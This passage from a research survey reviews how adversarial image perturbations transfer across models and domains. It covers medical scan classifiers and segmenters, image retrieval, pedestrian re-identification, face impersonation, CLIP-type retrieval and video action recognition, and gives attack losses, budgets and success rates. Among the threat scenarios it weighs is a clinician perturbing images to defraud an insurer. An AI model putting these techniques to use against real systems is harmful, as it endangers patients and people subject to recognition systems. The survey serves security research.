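HIT's tiled circles beat every attack here except BIA with the better surrogate. HIT is therefore a more demanding baseline than random noise for any cross-domain attack, since it shows how well a regular texture works without information from a network. Compared with HIT, the relativistic generator's transfer to these datasets doesn't prove that it learned anything about features that different networks share. Stronger surrogates do help, as the attention version of BIA with DenseNet-169 left only 20.75% accuracy on the same three datasets, much lower than HIT's success rate would imply.

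### What each attacker has to have

The names "data-free" and "no-box" describe what an attacker lacks, which makes it easy to overlook what the attacker still needs.

| Attack | Pretrained network | Images besides the one attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original universal perturbation | Yes | Thousands from the target's domain |
| Fast Feature Fool, GD-UAP | Yes | None to compute the pattern, about 1,000 to decide when to stop |
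| Proxy images | Yes | Many, from almost anywhere |
| Prototype auto-encoder | No | About 20 with labels, from the target's domain |
| HIT | No | None |

In most data-free results, the surrogate and target are both ImageNet classifiers, so these aren't strict tests of cross-domain transfer. The Places-205 test comes closest. The twenty-image attack isn't a strict cross-domain test either, because its images come from the target's domain.

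Anyone can download an ImageNet classifier, so attackers rarely lack a pretrained network. They are more likely to face a choice between a public model trained on a different domain and a few images from the target's domain. Li and colleagues tested only ImageNet classifiers and face models, for which good public surrogates exist. An experiment could compare these options by attacking a bird classifier with an ImageNet surrogate and, separately, with an auto-encoder trained on twenty bird photographs.

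## Do natural-image perturbations fool medical imaging models?

A perturbation computed on a natural-image model can badly mislead a medical model built from that model. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the public Segment Anything model to cut the score of a CT-scan version from 82 to 5, with a perturbation budget of 10. The evidence for less closely related models is thin. Two studies of medical classifiers examine the role of ImageNet weights in detail, but both compute the perturbation on a network trained for the medical task. Neither tests whether a perturbation computed on an ordinary ImageNet classifier fools a medical one.

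### Medical images and borrowed weights

X-rays and CT scans are greyscale and smooth over large areas, and the sign of disease may be a faint shadow. Photographs of skin, retinas and stained tissue have a narrower range of colours than everyday photographs. Perturbations are therefore easier to see in medical images. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) could already see a perturbation of about 2.5 on X-rays, while one of the same size was almost invisible on eye and tissue images.

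Other features of medical imaging help the attacker. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point out that clinics take images from fixed positions with fixed exposure, so a perturbation doesn't have to survive changes of angle or light. Specialists also disagree about borderline cases, which makes a wrong answer harder to spot. And many medical models choose between only two answers, so any error produces the answer the attacker wants.

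Developers usually start from ImageNet weights because labelled medical images are scarce, as *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) explains. It is less clear what the networks keep from ImageNet. *Transfusion* (2019) found that copying only the scale of the pretrained weights, without the features, made training much faster. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum et al., 2022) found that reused features matter a good deal. This difference matters for security because reused features, unlike the scale of the weights, may carry over weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

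### What shared pretraining does to transfer

Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 models to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They then attacked each classifier with perturbations made on a second ResNet-50, trained independently for the same task. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 0.01% on eye images, from 94.9% to 15.1% on X-rays and from 87.6% to 37.9% on skin images. The eye classifier had only two classes to choose from, so 0.01% accuracy means the attack reversed nearly every diagnosis. But the two networks in each pair shared an architecture, and presumably also their ImageNet weights and training images.

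Bortsova and colleagues varied these factors separately. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 on three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease (two classes), labelling chest X-rays (14 findings plus "no finding"), and detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes (two classes). Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. They generated the perturbations with one-step and iterative gradient attacks, limiting their size to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale.

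They report AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that scores every image the same has an AUC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the model tends to score healthy images higher than diseased ones. In each table cell, the first figure is for a surrogate with the target's architecture, and the second is for a surrogate with the other architecture.

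| Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Eye | X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.69 |

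As a noise baseline, they shuffled each perturbation's pixels at random. At this budget, the shuffled versions lowered AUC by at most 0.01, so the damage comes from how the pixels are arranged. They ran this control only on networks with random starting weights, though pretrained ones are probably not far more sensitive to noise.

On eye images, sharing ImageNet pretraining mattered more than sharing an architecture. Perturbations from a pretrained surrogate with the other architecture lowered a pretrained target's score to 0.24, while those from a randomly initialized surrogate with the target's architecture left it at 0.80. The effect was weaker on X-rays and reversed on lymph node images, at least when the architectures matched.

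Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining raised transfer most where it also raised accuracy most. They suggest that networks that benefit more from ImageNet keep more of what they learned from it. This explanation fits the table, but three datasets are few to base a correlation on, and their own test with smaller training sets doesn't quite fit. With a tenth of the data, pretraining slightly lowered clean AUC on lymph nodes (0.79, against 0.81 without it) but slightly increased transfer.

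### When the attacker has other patients' images

Most earlier medical studies trained the surrogate on the target's own training images. Bortsova and colleagues instead split each dataset by patient and trained the surrogate on one half and the target on the other, which weakened the attacks. When both models had the same architecture and started from random weights, the target's AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on eye images, from 0.48 to 0.56 on X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 on lymph node images. The halves came from the same source, so attacks would probably be weaker still if the surrogate were trained on another hospital's images.

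A hospital with little data gets less protection from keeping its model secret if the model uses ImageNet weights. With only 3,906 eye images available for the target model, a pretrained network's score fell from 0.88 to 0.45 when attacked using a pretrained surrogate with a different architecture, trained on different patients. The score of a network trained from scratch hardly changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but it was a poor detector even before the attack. Bortsova and colleagues recommend avoiding standard architectures and pretrained weights in security-critical systems if accuracy doesn't drop too much, but here the model would lose most of its usefulness without pretrained weights.

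They also dispute the conclusion of *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) that medical models are easier to attack than photograph classifiers. That conclusion is based on white-box attacks, which need only tiny perturbations. In their own transfer tests, perturbations became visible before they reached their full effect.

### Universal patterns made from photographs

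In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) come closer to answering this question because their attacker has no medical images. They made universal perturbations from 100,000 ImageNet photographs and applied them to classifiers of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. However, they computed the gradients on the medical classifier itself, so the attack is white-box.

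The fooling rates need to be read with the number of classes in mind. If a pattern makes the model give one answer for everything, the fooling rate is

1 − (the share of clean images that already got that answer).

This is 50% with two balanced classes and 75% with four. The skin model classifies about 10% of clean images as melanoma, so a perturbation that made it classify every image as melanoma would have a fooling rate of about 90%.

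| | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Fooling rate if every image gets one answer | about 90% (melanoma) | 75% | 50% |
| ImageNet start, pattern from photographs | about 80% | about 60% | about 50% |
| Random start, pattern from photographs, twice the budget | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| Random start, pattern from medical images, twice the budget | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
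| Random start, random pattern, twice the budget | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

These results are for Inception-v3. Minagi and colleagues set the perturbation budget relative to the images. In the row for the ImageNet start, the pattern's Euclidean length is 4% of the average image's for skin images and X-rays. For retinal scans, the pattern's largest value is 8% of the average image's largest value, or at most about 20.

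Under natural-image perturbations, the X-ray model called nearly every image normal, so it no longer worked as a pneumonia detector even though it appeared only half fooled. Perturbations made from medical images instead caused it to swap the normal and pneumonia labels on almost every X-ray. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) had studied this second kind earlier in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*.

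This is probably because the X-ray model labels about 80% of ImageNet photographs as pneumonia, so an algorithm that tries to change as many of those labels as possible will push towards "normal". The same imbalance hampers attacks that target "pneumonia", because most of the photographs already have that label and the algorithm rarely updates the pattern. When Minagi and colleagues targeted "normal", Inception-v3 classified 97.6% of X-rays as normal, against 55.7% with a random pattern. When they targeted "pneumonia", it classified only 60.0% as pneumonia, against 45.0% with a random pattern. Results also vary by architecture. A pattern targeting melanoma succeeded on 97.1% of images with Inception-v3 but on only 10.5% with VGG-16, where a random pattern succeeded on 8.8%.

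Training the networks from scratch weakened the patterns made from photographs, most clearly on skin images and X-rays, where they fooled the networks less often even with twice the budget. But it also seems to have weakened the patterns made from medical X-rays, so a network without ImageNet weights may be harder to attack with this method. On retinal scans, photographs worked as well as medical images even without pretraining. This resembles the finding of Zhang, Benz and colleagues that almost any photographs can be used to make a universal pattern, provided the attacker has the network.

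Keeping patient scans secret therefore doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. Minagi and colleagues argue that public weights are common because researchers often release medical models. They also argue that an attacker could estimate a model's private weights from the public weights its training started from, but they didn't test this.

### From Segment Anything to CT scans

Xia and colleagues tested whether perturbations crafted on the public Segment Anything Model (SAM) fool a medical model that marks organs in abdominal CT scans. The medical model's developers adapted SAM's image encoder with LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to a network while keeping its original weights fixed, and retrained the decoder. The attacker needs the scan being attacked but no medical training images.

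The basic attack distorts the encoder's output. Fine-tuning changes every part of the encoder a little, so the gradient from the public version points in a slightly wrong direction for the medical one. To allow for this, Xia and colleagues maximise

‖Δₘ + (1/(m − 1)) Σᵢ rᵢΔᵢ‖,

where Δᵢ is the change that the perturbation causes in the output of the encoder's i-th part, m is the last part, the sum runs over the earlier ones, and the rᵢ are random noise. The noise stands in for the unknown effect of fine-tuning. They also start from a universal pattern learned on 20,000 natural images.

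The score is the Dice coefficient, twice the area shared by the predicted and true organ divided by the sum of their areas. It was 81.88 on clean scans. At a budget of 10, a momentum attack on SAM's features lowered it to 40.83, the best earlier method to 25.7, and the new method to 5.22. The random mixing accounts for nearly all of the new method's effect, since it lowered the score to 6.34 without the universal pattern.

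The comparison has no noise baseline, but the methods share a perturbation budget, so perturbation size alone can't explain the gap between 40.83 and 5.22. A model could get a Dice score near zero either by segmenting the wrong organs or by no longer segmenting any.

This is a strict cross-domain test by the usual definition, although the target and surrogate are very closely related. The change of domain still made a difference. On photographs of camouflaged objects, with another model built from SAM, the momentum attack did almost as much damage as the new method. Such close relationships may be common in medical imaging. *Secure yet fragile* describes a system for several kinds of medical image that uses the public CLIP image encoder unchanged, so an attacker who guessed the encoder would have an exact copy of that part of the target.

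### Medical vision-language models

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, used four CLIP models as surrogates to attack six vision-language models, two of them specialised in medicine. Their attack uses a medical segmentation model to find the diagnostically important region, then perturbs only ten square background patches. It moves the patches' embeddings closer to those of a picture with a false diagnosis written on it, and shifts the surrogate's attention away from the important region.

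An AI judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 1, giving a higher score when the attack subtly changed the diagnosis than when it made the model name the wrong kind of scan. At a perturbation budget of 16, the attack scored 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier attacks, and 0.39 on the other medical model, MedVLM-R1.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a score for clean or noisy images. With the budget cut to 4, MedVLM-R1 still scored 0.25, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33. Part of the score probably reflects mistakes the models would make without the attack. CLIP's training data may also include medical images, so this is only roughly a natural-image attack.

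Other recent work relies less on natural images. *Medusa* (2025) attacks medical systems that retrieve reports and images before answering. It combines general and medical surrogate models because a perturbation made on only one kind may overfit to it. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* starts from pathology models, and its fixed pattern lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CONCH, a pathology model, from 95.6% to 78.9%.

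### Who could alter a scan?

An attacker has to change the image before the model receives it. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) mentions tampering with the data before analysis, breaking into the image-processing system, and modifying files in transit. Hospital security leaves openings for this. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on unprotected servers, though someone who can read a file can't necessarily replace it. AuntMinnie's *AI-cyberterrorism in radiology* says that an intruder who gets past the outer defences, for instance by walking into a scanner room at night, may find the internal network only loosely controlled.

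Critics reply that such an intruder has easier options. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that one attack on a healthcare detection model would need help from technical staff, who could simply bypass the model.

That objection applies less to people who legitimately send images to a model someone else runs. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, give the example of an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a classifier calls it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist, who controls the image but not the classifier, could perturb the image to get that result. A drug company could similarly alter the scans taken after treatment to make a trial look successful. Sending another patient's image would be simpler than perturbing the real one, which keeps the patient's identity intact, but the 2018 preprint argues that X-rays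 and retinal images are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect the swap.

Finlayson and colleagues said in 2019 that nobody had yet found such advanced attacks in health care. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson called attacks on imaging not very realistic at the time, having found no insurer or regulator that used computer vision for approvals. Finlayson also doubted that people would use them to hurt patients, since pacemaker hacks had been possible for over a decade and few people seemed tempted. Doctors might be more comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several than adding a perturbation.

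One proposed defence is to store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured and compare it with the image the model receives. This would detect any later change to the file, but not a printed pattern stuck on the camera lens by an ophthalmologist, a scenario the preprint describes.

A dishonest dermatologist would need a transfer attack, and the obvious choice would be to train a surrogate on medical images. Public datasets exist for skin lesions, diabetic eye disease and chest X-rays, and a clinic also has its own patients' images. An attacker is more likely to use a natural-image model when the disease is too rare for a public dataset, or when the target is built on a known public model such as SAM.

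## Can the perturbations mislead image retrieval, re-identification and face matching?

Perturbations can mislead these systems, and they often do so very effectively when the attacker already has a model from the same field. At a perturbation budget of 10, the strongest attack made on one face model caused other face models to mistake one person for another at least 64% of the time. This is transfer within one task, because the surrogate and the target both turn faces into embeddings. In the few experiments that start from a plain image classifier, untargeted perturbations did moderate damage, and an attempt to steer an unseen network towards a chosen picture failed almost completely.

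### Matching by distance

A retrieval system ranks the images in its collection by the distance between their embeddings and the query's. Person re-identification does the same with images of pedestrians from different cameras. Face matching usually accepts two images as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. The people or buildings in the test images typically don't appear in the training images, so the attacker can't just lower the score of the correct class.

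Most of these systems scale each embedding F(x) to length 1. Then ‖F(a) − F(b)‖² = 2 − 2F(a)·F(b), and a small distance means the same as a high cosine similarity. An untargeted attacker pushes the image away from the pictures xⱼ that ought to match it:

maximise Σⱼ ‖F(x + δ) − F(xⱼ)‖², with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

A targeted attacker pulls it towards one chosen picture x_t:

minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x_t)‖², with the same limit.

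The first attacker can succeed by moving in many different directions, while the second has to arrive near one point.

If a perturbation increased the query's distance from every image in the collection by the same amount, the order of the results would stay the same. Attacks on rankings therefore usually also pull unrelated images closer to the query.

For retrieval, mAP averages the precision at the position of each correct match for a query, then averages the result over all queries. Rank-1 accuracy, also called R@1, is the share of queries whose first result is correct.

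### Searching for landmarks

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, made universal perturbations for networks that find photographs of the same building. The networks had AlexNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-101 backbones, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on landmark photographs. A pooling step condenses the backbone's feature map into one vector, for example by keeping each channel's maximum. One version of the attack minimises

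L = Σ [α + d(F(x + δ), f_far) − d(F(x + δ), f_near)]₊,

where f_near is the embedding of a similar picture, f_far that of a very different one, d the distance and α a margin. The bracket [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero, so a pair stops counting once the wrong picture is closer than the right one by the margin. A stronger version works on the whole ranking and gives more weight to changes near the top.

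When the surrogate was the target itself, the ranking version lowered the mAP of a ResNet-101 system from 86.2 to 31.7 on pictures of Oxford and from 90.7 to 32.1 on pictures of Paris. Averaged over several mAP and precision scores, it reduced this system's clean performance by 68%, while a universal perturbation made with a classification loss reduced it by only 24%. On one VGG-16 system the gap was small (68% against 62%), so the choice of loss doesn't always matter this much.

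The next table gives the average loss of performance by surrogate, as a percentage of the clean scores, for two targets that use the same kind of pooling.

| Surrogate | AlexNet target | VGG-16 target |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, random weights | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Retrieval model, other architecture | 14.3–16.3 | 10.8–22.4 |
| ImageNet model, same architecture | 33.0 | 28.9 |
| Same architecture, trained to copy the target's rankings | 39.7 | 44.7 |
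| Retrieval model, same architecture, other pooling | 34.9 | 60.2 |
| The target itself | 56.9 | 63.7 |

The ImageNet row tests cross-task transfer. An ImageNet model with the target's architecture was a better surrogate than a landmark model with a different architecture, even though the landmark model performed the target's task. The weights mattered too, because a surrogate with the same architecture but random weights achieved almost nothing. The targets were fine-tuned from ImageNet weights and evidently kept many of the original weaknesses.

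This attacker had some advantages that an outsider might lack. Li and colleagues trained the perturbations on landmark photographs similar to the targets' training images, so the test isn't strictly cross-domain. They also didn't try an ImageNet surrogate with a different architecture, which an attacker who knows nothing about the target would probably have.

Image size matters too, since retrieval systems accept pictures of many sizes. A pattern trained only at 362 pixels reduced the AlexNet target's performance by 17%. Training with random sizes from 256 to 1,024 pixels increased the reduction to 57%.

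### Hiding one picture behind another

Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, studied the targeted problem for a benign purpose. Suppose a user wants to know whether a private photograph appears in a search engine's index, but doesn't want to upload it. The user could instead upload a picture of a flower, altered so that its embedding matches the private photograph's. The attack minimises

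L = 1 − F(x)·F(x_t) + λ‖x − x_c‖²,

where x_c is the flower and x_t the private photograph. In most tests λ was 0, so nothing limited the size of the change. The optimisation started from the flower, and in practice the result stayed much closer to the flower than to the private picture.

Here a successful attack leaves mAP unchanged, because the altered flower image should retrieve the same results as the real query. A large drop in mAP means the attack failed.

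Both the surrogates and the retrieval systems were ImageNet classifiers without their final layers. In the easier tests they used the same backbone, which makes the attack white-box except for the later steps.

Not knowing the pooling method was a small obstacle. A picture optimised on AlexNet for one kind of pooling lost at most 4.4 points of mAP under four other kinds. Optimising for three kinds together cut the largest loss to 0.5 points. Matching the histogram of each channel's activations, which fixes the result of any pooling method that ignores position, gave a largest loss of 0.8 points.

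The attack was harder when the retrieval system's image resolution was unknown. With ResNet-18 and the histogram method, the altered picture came within 2 points of the real query's mAP on the Paris collection at the original size. When the system shrank pictures to 512 pixels, the altered picture's mAP was 29.0, compared with 49.7 for the real query. Blurring the picture during optimisation raised its mAP to 37.8. Adversarial patterns contain a lot of fine detail, and different ways of shrinking an image treat that detail differently.

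Among the embedding attacks, the clearest failure of plain ImageNet surrogates came on a network unknown to the attacker. Tolias and colleagues optimised pictures on AlexNet and ResNet-18 together, then used them as queries on VGG-16. On the Paris collection mAP was 6.6, against 54.0 for the real queries, and on a collection of holiday photographs it was 13.1, against 85.7. The search results had little to do with the private picture, even though all three networks had been trained on ImageNet and the attacker could change the pixels without limit.

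### Recognising pedestrians

In most re-identification attacks the surrogate is itself a re-identification model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, trained a perturbation generator with the loss

L = Σ [max ‖F(x′) − F(x_d)‖² − min ‖F(x′) − F(x_s)‖² + Δ]₊,

where x_d ranges over pictures of other people in the batch, x_s over other pictures of the same person, and Δ is a margin. Lowering the loss pulls in the most distant stranger and pushes away the closest picture of the right person. A misclassification loss supplements it.

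At a budget of 16, the generator lowered the rank-1 accuracy of AlignedReID, its own surrogate, from 91.8% to 1.4% on Market-1501, and mAP from 79.1 to 2.3. Rank-1 accuracy was 4.5% with the mis-ranking loss alone and 28.5% with a conventional misclassification loss. The full attack was much weaker at a budget of 10, where rank-1 accuracy was 24.4%.

The table gives rank-1 accuracy (%) when the attacker used AlignedReID as the surrogate against other targets.

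| What differs | Surrogate's data → target | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Market-1501 → HACNN, same data | 90.6 | 14.8 |
| Architecture | Market-1501 → PCB, same data | 88.6 | 31.7 |
| Dataset | Market-1501 → AlignedReID on CUHK03 | 61.5 | 4.9 |
| Dataset | CUHK03 → AlignedReID on Market-1501 | 91.8 | 34.3 |
| Both | Market-1501 → HACNN on CUHK03 | 48.0 | 3.6 |
| Both | Market-1501 → LSRO on DukeMTMC | 72.0 | 19.4 |

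Wang and colleagues describe the attack across datasets as almost as good as the white-box one. That fits the transfer from Market-1501 to CUHK03, where mAP fell from 59.6 to 6.0, but not the reverse, where mAP fell from 79.1 to 28.2 and about a third of the queries still had a correct first result. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) argues that re-identification attacks have to work across datasets because the models routinely receive pictures of new people in unfamiliar surroundings.

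Random noise also hurts these systems. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019), Gaussian noise lowered the mAP of a ResNet-50 model on Market-1501 from 72.2 to 53.7, while the trained attack lowered it to 1.0. In a test by Wang and colleagues at a budget of 40, uniform noise left rank-1 accuracy at 51.1% and their learned perturbation left it at 39.7%, so noise accounted for most of the damage. This test probably changed only some of the pixels, since the full attack at that budget left accuracy at 0%. The transfer results have no noise baseline, but noise could hardly explain a fall from 61.5% to 4.9% at a much smaller budget.

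### From a classifier to a pedestrian model

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested cross-task transfer directly in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*. Their generator learns to perturb an image so that its feature vector changes direction but keeps about the same length. A second output concentrates the perturbation on the main object. They trained the generator against a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten ImageNet classes, then applied it to pictures of pedestrians. The table compares this classifier with re-identification surrogates from the same paper.

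| Surrogate | Target | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 classifier, ten ImageNet classes | IDE, Market-1501 | 63.3 | 38.6 |
| PCB, Market-1501 | Mudeep, CUHK03 | 30.1 | 12.6 |
| AlignedReID, CUHK03 | HACNN, Market-1501 | 75.3 | 35.5 |
| HACNN, Market-1501 | AlignedReID, CUHK03 | 59.6 | 7.8 |
| Mudeep, CUHK03 | PCB, Market-1501 | 70.7 | 1.1 |
| The target itself | IDE, Market-1501 | 63.3 | 2.6 |

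The perturbation made with a classifier removed 39% of its target's mAP. Those made with re-identification surrogates each removed at least half, even though each surrogate differed from its target in both architecture and dataset. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, but it suggests that an attacker benefits from a surrogate trained for the target's task.

The classifier may contribute less than 39%. The paper has no noise baseline, and in the 2019 test on the same dataset, Gaussian noise removed 26% of mAP, though with a different model and perhaps a different budget. Lu and colleagues set their budget to 0.1 without giving the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that budget is 25.5 on the usual 0–255 scale.

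In the reverse direction, a generator trained against the pedestrian model lowered the ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy from 94.0% to 43.1%. That is within the range for transfer between classifiers in the same paper, where a generator trained on ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of four other architectures to between 17.6% and 49.0%.

Lu and colleagues consider cross-task attacks impractical because an attacker would know what task a real system performs and could choose a surrogate model for the same task. This seems right for pedestrian re-identification and face matching, where public models are easy to find. The argument is weaker for a company's private product search, which may have no public counterpart.

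### Impersonating a face

In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) used only face models as surrogates. They tried to make each of 100 source faces match each of 100 target faces. None of the 10,000 pairs matched before the attack. At the threshold they used, a model wrongly accepts about 0.1% of pairs of different people, so accidental matches can explain very little of the attack's success.

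The people in a face-matching test aren't in the model's training set, so a label-based attack pushes the source face towards the training identity that most resembles the target face. Pulling the source face's embedding directly towards the target's worked better. With a surrogate trained on the VGGFace2 dataset and a perturbation budget of 10, the match rate on three models trained on other datasets rose from 16–32% with the label-based attack to 32–66% with the embedding attack. With a surrogate trained on the smaller WebFace dataset, it rose from 1–2% to 5–11%.

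Zhong and Deng then added momentum and random changes to the input. Their own method, DFANet, also switches off a random part of the surrogate's convolutional outputs at each step, so the perturbation has to work on many slightly different networks. Each row of the table gives the range of match rates (%) over 12 pairs of surrogate and target.

| What differs | Basic embedding attack | With momentum and input changes | With DFANet as well |
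|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | 5.0–66.0 | 50.2–91.9 | 64.0–96.8 |
| Training loss | 6.4–61.3 | 73.4–96.7 | 82.3–98.3 |
| Architecture | 4.2–52.1 | 54.2–99.0 | 64.8–99.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the two older techniques. DFANet adds less, and in a test of different run lengths, the version with DFANet did worse than the version without it at first and overtook it only after more steps. The main runs used 1,500 steps. Each row changes one factor at a time, but a commercial face service probably differs from the surrogate in all three.

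The targeted attack transfers well between face models, whereas Tolias and colleagues' attack failed on VGG-16 even without a pixel budget. Zhong and Deng suggest that different face models have similar embedding spaces. That is plausible, since they all learn to place pictures of one person close together, while an ImageNet classifier never learns to do this for buildings. Attacks also succeed more easily on faces because the embedding only has to cross a threshold, rather than reproduce a whole list of search results. Dropout might also have made Tolias and colleagues' pictures transfer better, but they didn't use it.

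If both pictures in a pair carry the same universal perturbation, their embeddings can become more similar. Zhong and Deng noticed this when they tested GD-UAP, the data-free universal attack, and removed pairs in which both pictures had been altered. Someone who adds one fixed pattern to every photograph to avoid recognition could therefore become easier to recognize.

### Retrieval with CLIP-type embeddings

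Recent work mostly attacks models that embed images and text together and can retrieve a photograph's caption or a caption's photograph. The surrogates are also such models, usually CLIP, ALBEF or TCL, so these tests measure transfer between embedding models and don't show how well an ImageNet classifier would work as a surrogate.

The attacks often change the caption as well as the image, which makes their main results hard to compare with those of other studies. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace one word in the caption and perturb the image with a budget of only 2. At each step, their image attack tries ten random mixtures of current and earlier gradients as directions and uses those that disrupt the match between image and text. The table gives success rates (%) on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned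 photographs, with a CLIP vision transformer as the surrogate. An attack succeeds if it makes the first retrieved result wrong.

| Target | What changes | Image finds caption | Caption finds image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a ResNet-101 | Image and text | 83.5 | 84.7 |
| ALBEF | Image and text | 32.0 | 49.9 |
| TCL | Image and text | 33.8 | 53.0 |
| TCL | Text only | 20.1 | 40.4 |
| TCL | Image only | 13.9 | 18.7 |

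Changing a single word damaged TCL more than the image perturbation did. The figures for the image perturbation are also low compared with those for faces, but its budget is a fifth as large. Transfer to another CLIP model was much stronger than transfer to ALBEF or TCL, even though the two CLIP models have different image architectures. Transfer was also asymmetric, with success rates of 62.3% and 69.9% on the CLIP transformer when ALBEF was the surrogate.

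Shen and colleagues used ALBEF to create perturbed images for a retrieval task, then gave them to BLIP, a captioning model. BLIP's CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 133.0 to 104.6. The perturbations transferred across tasks, though both models had learned from large collections of images and text.

The attack in *Bridging the Task Gap* divides its perturbation budget between a perturbation made on CLIP and one made on a detection or segmentation model built from CLIP. A small share of the budget was enough to harm CLIP's retrieval, while detection needed a larger share. Because the attacker computes gradients on both models, this shows that one image can mislead two known systems, but not that the perturbation transfers to an unknown one.

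A wrong first result may not matter much to someone who looks through the first ten. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) perturbs only the image, again with a CLIP transformer as the surrogate. On TCL, the correct caption lost first place for 5.4% of images but left the top ten for only 0.2%. For searches from caption to image, the figures were 10.6% and 1.8%. The paper describes this damage as too small to be much of a threat in practice. Changing the text as well helps, but *On Success and Simplicity* still reports only a 17.6% success rate at keeping correct captions out of the top ten, almost twice that of an earlier attack.

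## Do perturbations made on image models fool video action recognition?

Perturbations made on ImageNet classifiers often fool networks that recognise actions in video. At a perturbation budget of 16, the best-known attack succeeds on 66% to 78% of clips, depending on the dataset. Many of those actions are recognisable from a single frame, so the networks attacked may behave much like image classifiers. But an image-based attack also roughly halves accuracy on a dataset where motion matters more, so relying on motion doesn't seem to protect a network.

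### What a video classifier adds

A video classifier takes a clip, often 8 to 64 frames, and predicts the action. Many use 3D convolutions, whose filters cover a patch of the image across several frames. SlowFast has two branches, one processing few frames and the other many. Non-local networks (NL) link distant frames, and temporal pyramid networks (TPN) combine features at several speeds. TimeSformer, a transformer, applies attention within and between frames.

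A single frame can still reveal a lot about the action, since a swimming pool suggests swimming. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured how much networks rely on such static cues. They compared each network's activations on pairs of videos with the same appearance but shuffled frames, and on pairs with the same motion but a different visual style. Most networks relied more on static information than on motion, especially in early layers. The main exception was SlowFast's fast branch.

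### Perturbing a video frame by frame

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, introduced an attack called I2V, which treats each frame as a separate picture:

1. Pass the clean frame through an ImageNet classifier and record the features of a middle layer.
2. Add a tiny constant to every pixel, so that the optimisation has a gradient to start from.
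3. Take 60 optimisation steps that lower the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features.
4. Clip the perturbation to the budget and put the frames back in order.

Wei and colleagues attacked NL, SlowFast and TPN, each in a 50-layer and a 101-layer version. They used one clip per class from Kinetics-400 (400 actions) and UCF-101 (101 actions), choosing only clips that all six models classified correctly. The table gives average success rates (%) and includes dispersion reduction, the attack that flattens a feature map.

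| Surrogate | UCF-101, dispersion reduction | UCF-101, I2V | Kinetics-400, dispersion reduction | Kinetics-400, I2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 20.8 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 58.2 |
| SqueezeNet | 14.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 | 54.3 |
| VGG-16 | 17.3 | 35.8 | 27.5 | 55.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.3 | 62.0 | 41.4 | 75.0 |
| All four together | – | 65.7 | – | 77.9 |

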